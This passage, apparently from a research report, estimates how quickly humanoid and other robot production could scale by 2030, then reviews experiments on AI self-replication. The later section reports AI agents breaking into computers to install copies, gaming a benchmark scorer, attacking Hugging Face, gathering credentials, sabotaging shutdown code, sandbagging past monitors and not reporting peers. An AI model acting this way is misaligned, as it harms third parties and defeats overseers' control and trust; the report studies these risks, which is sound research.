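| UBTech | 10,000 a year at Liuzhou, China | 921 full-size humanoids sold in the first half of 2026 |
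| Agility | 10,000 a year at its RoboFab factory | About 150 to 500 a year |
| AGIBOT | – | 5,168 robots shipped in 2025 |

Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had started producing its Optimus humanoid in Fremont. It still gave no production figure or price, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The first robots will collect data in a training programme before they do productive work. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants to build 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). But 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reports that Musk does not expect deliveries to other companies until about the end of 2027, because Tesla still has to improve the robot's AI, reliability and working life.

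UBTech opened its Liuzhou factory on 12 September 2026 and says the line can finish a robot every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one eight-hour shift every working day for a year. Running around the clock could raise output to about 50,000 a year without a new building, if the line kept working and suppliers could deliver the parts. Nobody can check either figure until the factory has run for some time.

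Another American company, Figure, says the first production line at its BotQ factory will be able to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, according to The Robot Report. AGIBOT offers better evidence of how fast a company can expand. It had made its 10,000th robot by late March 2026, and the second 5,000 took three months, according to IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*. That pace is roughly four times the company's 2025 average, though again from a small start.

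### Growth in wartime

Denain and Rivière compare how fast output grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. The first two columns of figures give the factor by which output grew each year, and the other columns are calculated from those two.

| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Increase in the growth factor | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 times | 8 months |
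| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| World production of FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 times | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 16 months |

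At the earlier rate, US fighter production would have doubled in about three years. An industry that made 1,000 planes a year would have grown to about 2,000 a year in that time, compared with about 22,000 a year at the wartime rate.

Some of the wartime growth came from redirecting existing industry. American car factories, for example, switched to military vehicles using buildings, machine tools and trained workers they already had. An AI that gained control of a country's car plants could convert them to make robots in the same way, but only once, and further doublings would need new factories. The wartime figures are therefore a better guide to how fast one favoured industry can grow than to how fast a whole economy can.

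Synthetic rubber production grew even faster than fighter production, but it started from almost nothing. If an industry makes 1,000 tons a year and its output grows 4.65 times annually, it makes only about 22,000 tons a year two years later. The United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry, despite wartime urgency and huge government spending. Humanoid robot production is also starting from a low level today, so it can multiply many times and still be small.

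The war in Ukraine had a much weaker effect on world production of FPV drones, small aircraft that pilots fly using live video from an onboard camera. The annual growth factor rose only from 1.11 to 1.32, though the increase was probably much sharper among producers supplying the war. Yet production started in artisan workshops and reached more than 2 million drones a year without traditional factories. Producers of simple goods can therefore respond quickly to demand even without new factories, although a humanoid is much harder to build in a workshop.

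Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases, the shock multiplied the growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They apply the same increase to robots. Quadruped production now multiplies by about 2.3 each year, so after a shock it would multiply by about 3.2 to 5.1. They estimate that quadruped production would double every five to eight months, and that production of robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones would double every 10 to 16 months.

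This method has some support for quadrupeds, because US tank production was growing at a similar rate before it accelerated. It is less convincing for robotic arms, whose production grows by a factor of only about 1.09 a year. The slow-growing industries in the table later grew by factors of 1.32 to 4.65 a year.

Robots that could replace manual workers might attract far more investment than any of these products, though private investors could not order car factories to switch products as wartime governments did. Wartime production also fell sharply as soon as demand disappeared, and companies making robots for sale would face the same risk.

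### How soon new factories could open

After a sudden rise in demand, output could not grow much faster than current trends until new factories opened. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months and could take as little as six to nine. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Tesla's Shanghai factory began trial production of cars eight months after the company broke ground, which included the time to install the equipment and get the production line working.

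Plans for another robot factory fit the Western estimate fairly well. FANUC America (2026), part of a Japanese company that makes industrial robots, announced an 840,000-square-foot building in Michigan in March 2026 and expects to complete it in late 2027. The building would provide space for a possible expansion of robot production, so production might not be able to start as soon as the building is complete.

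Western companies can save time by converting existing plants. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles, and Denain and Rivière expect a full conversion to take six to ten months. Tesla was slightly quicker at Fremont, where it announced the start of Optimus production about five and a half months after the last cars left the old line in early May 2026. But it had announced the change in January, and starting a line takes much less time than bringing it to full output.

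Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 times the area of Tesla's Texas factory. They base this on RoboFab, assuming that its 70,000 square feet could produce 60 per cent of its target of 10,000 robots a year. UBTech's plan for Liuzhou requires a similar amount of space per robot, but that figure also relies on a production target. At RoboFab's actual output of no more than 500 robots a year, 10 million humanoids would need at least 1.4 billion square feet. A factory that is still starting up is a poor guide to how much a fully operating one could produce in the same space, but no humanoid factory has yet shown that it can reach the assumed output per square foot.

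Denain and Rivière estimate that the new factories would also need about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to operate them. Most of the jobs would not require advanced skills, so companies could train workers while builders finished the factories.

### The shortage of precision gears

A robot's motors spin fast but produce little turning force. A *reducer* is a set of gears that slows the motion and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, and they must be very precise.

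The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type that suits heavily loaded joints such as the hips. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid uses six, so current production could supply 500,000 robots a year. The world also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which are common in elbows, and at four per robot the limit is the same. The real limit is lower because other industries also need reducers.

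The limit is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. If production kept doubling every six months, it would reach the limit after roughly five doublings, or about two and a half years. The next shortages would follow soon afterward. Current supplies of another kind of reducer would be enough for about 1 million humanoids a year, and supplies of torque sensors and precise position sensors for about 1.25 million. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are much less of a problem. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 per cent of the cameras the world makes.

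Robots with more skilful hands could make the gear shortage worse. Each hand of the current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints. If most manufacturers adopted hands this complex, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Even with simpler hands, Denain and Rivière think the world's present supply could support only half of Tesla's target of a million robots a year. Early robots might not need complex hands, since warehouse work and light manufacturing do not always require great dexterity, and better software can make up for simple hands.

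Suppliers can make more gear reducers without the clean rooms that chip factories need, and Chinese companies are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect production to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand rose sharply, they think production could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They estimate that a limited supply of reducers would slow an expansion in robot production but not stop it.

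### Projections for 2030

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become far more useful at the end of 2027. They expect humanoid production to be about 200,000 a year by then, after its growth has slowed to one doubling every nine months. If production then grew at the wartime rates, it would reach between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

They think the delays and shortages make a lower figure more likely, because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories and increasing the supply of parts, leaving only about two years of rapid growth. The table shows their estimates of yearly output at the end of 2030.

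| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Would need unusually good progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Even the lowest range for humanoids would mean doubling output about every nine or ten months from 2025. That is slightly faster than Binder's estimate for a whole automated economy, which would have to produce its own materials and power, while a robot maker can buy them from other industries.

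The projections do not conflict much with Lee's view that the world would need 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million cheap, capable humanoids. If output reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and stayed there, the total would pass 100 million around 2040. Further doublings of output would make that date several years earlier. But Lee counts those 10 to 20 years from the first robot with a person's physical abilities, and nobody knows whether one will exist by 2027.

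Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help build other robots, and they do not model expansion directed by an AI more capable than people. Both could speed up expansion. They expect robot labour to matter only after companies have put many capable robots to work, so leaving it out should affect their estimates less for the first few years than for later ones. Their precedents cannot show how large the effect would be, because people ran all of those expansions.

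### What robots already do in robot factories

Industrial robots already do much of the work of making industrial robots. At FANUC's Tsukuba plant, robots load raw pieces of metal into machine tools. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes 13 groups, each with four to six robots and as many machine tools, that can run for long periods without people. A conveyor takes the finished parts to a robot factory next door.

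FANUC automates some production steps more than others. According to its *Introduction of Factories*, robots do everything from mounting circuit boards to testing in the production of servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive a robot's motors. Machines also move and test finished robots. But people work alongside robots to assemble spindles for machine tools and the heavy parts of some other machines. According to the IFR, FANUC was making about 8,000 robots a month around the time it produced its 750,000th, although it had capacity for 11,000. Its output seems to have been limited by orders rather than capacity.

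Most of these robots repeat movements that engineers have programmed. Another Japanese manufacturer, Yaskawa, now uses robots that can plan some of their own actions to assemble more robots of the same kind. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* reports that letting the robots retry after a mistake raised their success rate at fastening screws from 99 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent.

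That improvement matters because a UBTech humanoid contains over 2,000 screws, according to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*. A robot that fastened 2,000 screws with a 99 per cent success rate would get about 20 wrong. At 99.9 per cent, it would get about two wrong, and if mistakes were independent, only about one humanoid in seven would have none. Someone would still have to find and correct the mistakes in the rest, and screws are among the simpler parts of assembly.

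Humanoids do less of the work. UBTech presents Liuzhou as a factory where robots make robots, but its own humanoids mainly unload pallets, load materials and carry parts. Sözcü reports that human workers, robotic arms and other specialised machines still do much of the precision assembly. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) notes that UBTech has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do on their own. A Chinese humanoid production line that opened in March 2026 is billed as fully automated, but the trade blog Xpert.Digital reports that engineers there still adjust the workstations, wire delicate electronics by hand and clamp finished robots into test equipment.

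Rivière and Denain (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Works* that a robot may also perform well in a demonstration but fail in ordinary use. Figure's trial at a BMW car factory is more informative because it lasted for months. The robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in over 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Figure published these numbers itself, though BMW has not disputed them. They are good evidence that a humanoid can do one useful job repeatedly. But the robot only loaded parts for welding, and one working around the clock, as Binder assumes, would reach 1,250 hours in under eight weeks.

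Some companies are testing humanoids further up the supply chain. Texas Instruments has bought UBTech robots for its chip plants, and MERICS notes that UBTech uses Texas Instruments components in its robots. If the trials succeed, humanoids could help make parts for more humanoids. MERICS describes UBTech's partnerships with large technology companies as pilots and concept tests.

If humanoids could do every job in an assembly plant, finding workers for new plants would quickly stop being a problem. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 80,000 to 240,000 of them to replace all their staff, assuming each did half as much work as a person. That is three to nine days of output. But Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the suppliers that make them also employ people. If robots could only do assembly, production would still be limited by how fast suppliers could make parts such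 as gears.

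## Experiments on whether AI systems copy themselves or gather resources

Robots already help make robots, but people decide how many to make. To find out whether an AI would make that decision itself, researchers would have to give it the opportunity and watch what it did. The closest experiments so far use software, because a language model can try to copy itself to another computer within hours, while a test with real factories would take years.

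An AI that can copy itself may never do so, or may do so only when told to, as backup software does. Copying is an instrumental goal only if the AI does it unasked because copies would help with something else. News reports tend to call all of these "self-replication", although the best-known experiments have tested whether an AI can copy itself or will do so when told.

### The steps of copying

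To run somewhere new, a model must get a copy of its weights (its parameters) and a computer that can run them, then start the copy there and keep it running. RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the skills for these steps separately. In one task the model must buy time on a cloud provider's computers, and in another it must pass the identity checks that financial services require.

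AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble starting a copy on another computer and keeping access to it.

A model that succeeds at 60 per cent of separate tasks would copy itself much less often than that, because it would have to complete every stage without anyone noticing. With four independent stages and a 60 per cent chance at each, it would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. If its chances were 90, 90, 40 and 20 per cent, which have the same average but are closer to the pattern AISI found, it would succeed about 6 per cent of the time. The tasks are also simpler than their real equivalents, and AISI thought the models it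 tested, all released by October 2025, were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

### Copying on instruction

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested a longer sequence in May 2026. It put models on a network of computers with deliberate security flaws and told them to break into another computer and start a working model there. *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*, a Croatian news report from tportal, gives the success rates.

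| Model making the attempt | Model it had to install | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% |
| A smaller Qwen model | Itself | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% |

Only the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their GPT and Claude models, so Palisade had those models install Qwen instead. To copy itself, a GPT or Claude model would first have had to steal its own weights, which the experiment did not test. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* gives the mistaken impression that these models copied themselves too.

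In a longer run, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters spread across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction, with each new copy attacking the next computer. This took two hours and 41 minutes, or about 40 or 54 minutes per copy, depending on whether the four include the computer it started on. If every copy had kept making another every 54 minutes, there would have been about a thousand after nine hours. If only a third of the attempts had succeeded, and failures had taken as long as successes, the number would have doubled about every two hours and 10 minutes.

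Both speeds are far beyond anything possible with robots, and they support the assumption that copying software can be worthwhile even for short tasks. But Palisade had supplied the computers that the copies ran on, and such growth would otherwise last only as long as the copies kept finding computers that were badly defended and powerful enough to run them.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted by Futurism, thinks this was probably the first time an AI model had exploited security flaws to copy itself onto a new server. But he compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects that even moderate monitoring would make the results look much less alarming. He also points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every copy would be very noticeable. A model with 27 billion parameters would need about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is still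 far more than ordinary malware, which has copied itself between computers for decades.

Smaller models would be easier to move and could run on cheaper machines. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers warned that small models might be able to copy themselves onto inexpensive internet-connected devices within months. In one experiment, they ran a small model across 15 Android TV boxes. According to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the entire process. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model did complete its test, so the results probably depend heavily on how difficult researchers make the environment.

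According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics of Anthropic's work object that the experiments were simplified and that the model directing the devices ran somewhere else. If so, the devices depended on an outside supply, like a factory that imports its chips. They could run part of the system but would stop being useful if someone switched off the computer that supplied the rest.

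### Copying that nobody asked for

AISI reported no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Futurism mentions a simulation in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after learning it would be shut down. The two reports are compatible if "spontaneously" means without researchers first giving the model a reason to copy itself.

What such a simulation shows depends on the model's instructions. If they were to achieve a goal no matter what, the model might have copied itself largely because it was following them. Researchers can check by running the same model with the same files but no threat of shutdown, and again with the threat but no special emphasis on the goal. If the model copies itself equally often in every version, the threat is not the reason. Futurism doesn't report how often the model copied itself or any comparison of this kind,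 so its example shows only that the behaviour can occur.

SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes another Anthropic experiment, in which researchers gave three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, conflicting instructions for rewriting a shared program in another language. The agents used self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic designed the experiment to resemble behaviour it had already seen in real use.

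The agents used this malware as a weapon, and making more of it would not have given them more copies of Claude. The result is more relevant to whether an AI can trust its own copies. The three agents had the same weights but became opponents because their tasks conflicted, much like the rival paper-clip makers.

METR, an organisation that tests how dangerous AI models are, studied unreleased models with the help of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary, its May 2026 report found that models had the means, motive and opportunity to run small "rogue deployments", pursuing goals their developers might not share. Models that have a motive in some situations may not act on it regularly. But two months after the report, a large group of agents did something similar during an ordinary test.

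### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that would prove its success. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, and many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but during their search these agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

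Three investigators, including Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed, and described it in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an experimental OpenAI model that METR calls highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

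Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the agents as having escaped OpenAI's control. They certainly broke their instructions and crossed security boundaries, but they did so mainly in the hope of passing OpenAI's test. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour found these reasons, with most agents having several:

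| Reason in the agent's recorded reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

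The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. According to the same analysis, about 60 agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts.

#### Resources as a means to a score

The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials are the most relevant to expansion. The group took over an outside customer's rented computing environment, which gave it better internet access, and later obtained administrator credentials for a software repository inside OpenAI. It also built shared tools and automatic monitoring systems. Much of this work did not directly benefit the agent that did it. One agent reasoned that gaining general capabilities could help its peers.

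The agents expanded without any person telling them to, so this is better evidence for instrumental goals than a test in which researchers ask a model to copy itself.

But the evidence does not show that the agents sought resources for any purpose beyond the test. PHASEONE[big], an agent that coordinated much of the work, hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the target programs, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. METR notes that the agent's run may simply have ended around then. Each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not have used any resources after that, although other agents could. An AI that expected to run indefinitely might have behaved differently.

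The group grew because OpenAI launched more batches of agents and the new ones found the message board, not because agents copied themselves. PHASEONE[big] then got more done by giving the new agents work. It sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and agents often passed parts of their assignments on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. It could increase its workforce quickly by using agents that already existed, as an AI could by hiring people instead of building robots.

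An AI may gather resources that its goal does not require because it is wrong about the obstacles it faces. In this case, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they had read about the benchmark and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to METR's investigators, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have had perfect scores without attacking anyone. If they had known this, they would not have needed most of the capacity they built.

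#### Giving up a run for the group

Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, an agent could disable its own target program to see whether a modified version would replace it, but it would have almost no chance of recovering if none did. Several agents agreed to take such risks. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

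This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI trained on its own rewards will care only about its own results. It also goes against Omohundro's expectation that even copies with a shared goal would protect themselves. But many of the volunteers had little to lose, because some had almost used up their budgets and others believed they could no longer pass after seeing the flag. Other agents also pressed them to keep their promises. The agent that invented one of these experiments decided that the risk to its own score was too high and removed its experiment minutes before submitting.

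The pattern fits the earlier calculations, in which an AI with poor prospects should accept more risk. Time also mattered, as some agents with large budgets took on long research projects for the group, while recruiters looked for agents whose budgets were nearly spent. But the investigators found these examples in a very large set of records, and nobody has measured how an agent's willingness to take risks changed with its remaining budget.

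One agent also handed its work to a kind of successor. PHASEONE10841, which had started the main message board, met PHASEONE[big], a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent its notes to PHASEONE[big] so that the new agent could take over the research. Handing work to an agent with the same task and a larger budget carries much less of the risk that Salib describes.

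Even agents with similar goals had trouble working together. They set up rules for claiming jobs, pausing work and vetoing plans, but some ignored the rules or overwrote others' work. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. An AI that directed thousands of copies would have to solve similar problems, and it could have too many software copies to coordinate long before it ran short of chips.

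#### What the incident cannot settle

The 1,200 agents that used the message board were a small part of the total, only 6 per cent if OpenAI launched 20,000. METR analysed only those agents. The others may have had solvable tasks or may never have found the board. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined the attack. So agents already in a group of cheats were very likely to join its attack, but the figure doesn't show how likely an agent would be to start one.

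Training may explain some of the cooperation. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, though the investigators did not examine this. It is also unclear how much the agents would have done if every task had been solvable. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the experimental model under different conditions, but OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

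Experiments that change the training would reveal more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. If a model that never learned to collaborate still joined such a group, it would be more likely that cooperation followed from the goal alone.

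The records also contain only a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts agents falsified what some of their commands did, apparently as small tests. The investigation stopped at 13 July, although OpenAI reported that agents later broke into more of its systems. What they did with that access could help show whether they sought lasting resources.

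The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously, and a second AI reviewer suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators found no specific evidence of lying, but could not rule it out.

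### Replacements and successors

Futurism mentions other tests in which models got around attempts to deactivate them, and some sabotaged their shutdown code. An AI might do this only to finish its current task, and it could still have no objection to a better model replacing it later. These tests are therefore only indirect evidence about Salib's prediction that AIs will hold back from building stronger systems.

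The Hugging Face incident contains some evidence about whether models protect one another. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to what the others were doing, and none did so. Some thought that reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to contact anyone, which are more ordinary reasons than loyalty. Some raised concerns on the message board instead. A better test would give agents an easy way to report, then compare how often they reported another AI and how often they reported a person for the same thing.

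Some of Claude's ordinary work at Anthropic goes into building the models that will replace it. *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision.

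If Claude strongly objected to successors and acted on that openly, Anthropic could hardly give it so much of this work. That counts against a simple version of Salib's plateau, in which AIs of roughly human ability refuse to help. But people ordered the work, as in Conitzer's trial, so Claude's help doesn't show that it would choose to build a successor.

Claude may also have no goal that a successor would threaten, or it may not connect its present job with its own replacement, since fixing an error in a training program looks much like fixing one in any other program. In either case, its cooperation would be weak evidence of how an AI would act if it had a firm goal and understood that the next model might not share it.

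Reluctance could also be hard to see, because an AI that refused would risk retraining or replacement, so a more cautious one might accept the work and do it slightly badly. AISI has confirmed that models can deliberately perform worse when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its own tests and found no model reasoning about doing this without being asked. That is reassuring about models up to 2025, but AISI acknowledges that its monitors could have missed it. The amount of code a model writes doesn't show whether it is underperforming, because poor code can enter a codebase too.

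Percentages like this are hard to interpret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines an earlier Anthropic argument about the risks of automated research, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. It criticises a survey of how people used the models for its sample size, framing and the detail of its questions, and concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the overall risk. The September figure comes from a different measurement, so these criticisms do not apply to it directly. But "leading" research could mean anything from running a planned experiment to deciding what to study, and only the latter resembles a choice to build a successor.

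An experiment could distinguish reluctance from ordinary mistakes. Researchers could give a model the same programming task several times, telling it in some runs that the result will train its replacement, in others that it will train an unrelated system, and in others that it will only make the model's own hardware faster. Hidden tests would measure how well the model did. If Salib is right, a model that understands the risk should do worse when the replacement will be more capable and may have different goals, and better when the work only speeds up its own hardware. Equal performance in every case would be evidence against reluctance, unless the model had guessed the purpose of the test.

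### The missing choice about robots

None of these experiments put an AI in charge of robots and let it choose between using them and building more. Palisade's models copied software because researchers told them to. OpenAI's agents gained access, tools and help from other agents without being told to, but they could get all of these within hours. An AI that does this might not take on a project that lasts a year, such as building a factory.

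Researchers could study that choice before any AI controls enough real machines to make it, by having a model direct a simulation of the thousand robots from the opening example. The model should expand first for the ten-year task but start the eighteen-month task immediately. If it expanded in both cases, it would be seeking robots even when they did not help. If it expanded in neither, it might not seek robots as an instrumental goal, or it might have failed to work out that expanding would save time on the longer task. Researchers could check for that failure by asking it to calculate the finishing times.

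Researchers would also have to vary the instructions between runs, so that some allow building robots, some forbid it, and some don't mention it. A model that expanded when the instructions didn't mention building would be showing initiative, but it would be much more worrying if it expanded despite a ban. Researchers could also add a risk of shutdown during construction and see whether the model stopped building earlier, as it should.

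Such a simulation would still leave out much of what makes real expansion hard, including late deliveries, worn-out gears and objections from neighbours. The model might also realise that the factory was not real. In a few of AISI's transcripts, models noticed that they were in an evaluation and acted differently, so a model that built no extra robots in a simulation might still build them in a real factory.
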